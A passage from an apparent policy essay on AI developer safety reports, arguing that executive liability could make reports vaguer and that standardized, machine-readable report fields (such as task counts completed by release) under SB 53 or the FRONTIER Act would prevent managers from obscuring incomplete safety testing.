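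Finally, executives who had to sign safety reports might make them vaguer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a developer's public warnings and safety commitments can help to define what the law counts as reasonable care, so a company that breaks a specific promise could already have it used against them in a negligence suit. Personal liability would give executives another reason to write less.

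The best reply is to specify what a report must contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would require machine-readable reports so that others can check developers' claims more easily. A standard form could include fields for the number of tasks in each test and the number the company had finished by the day of release. To hide the gap, the manager in the example would then have had to enter a false number instead of relying on the word "completed".
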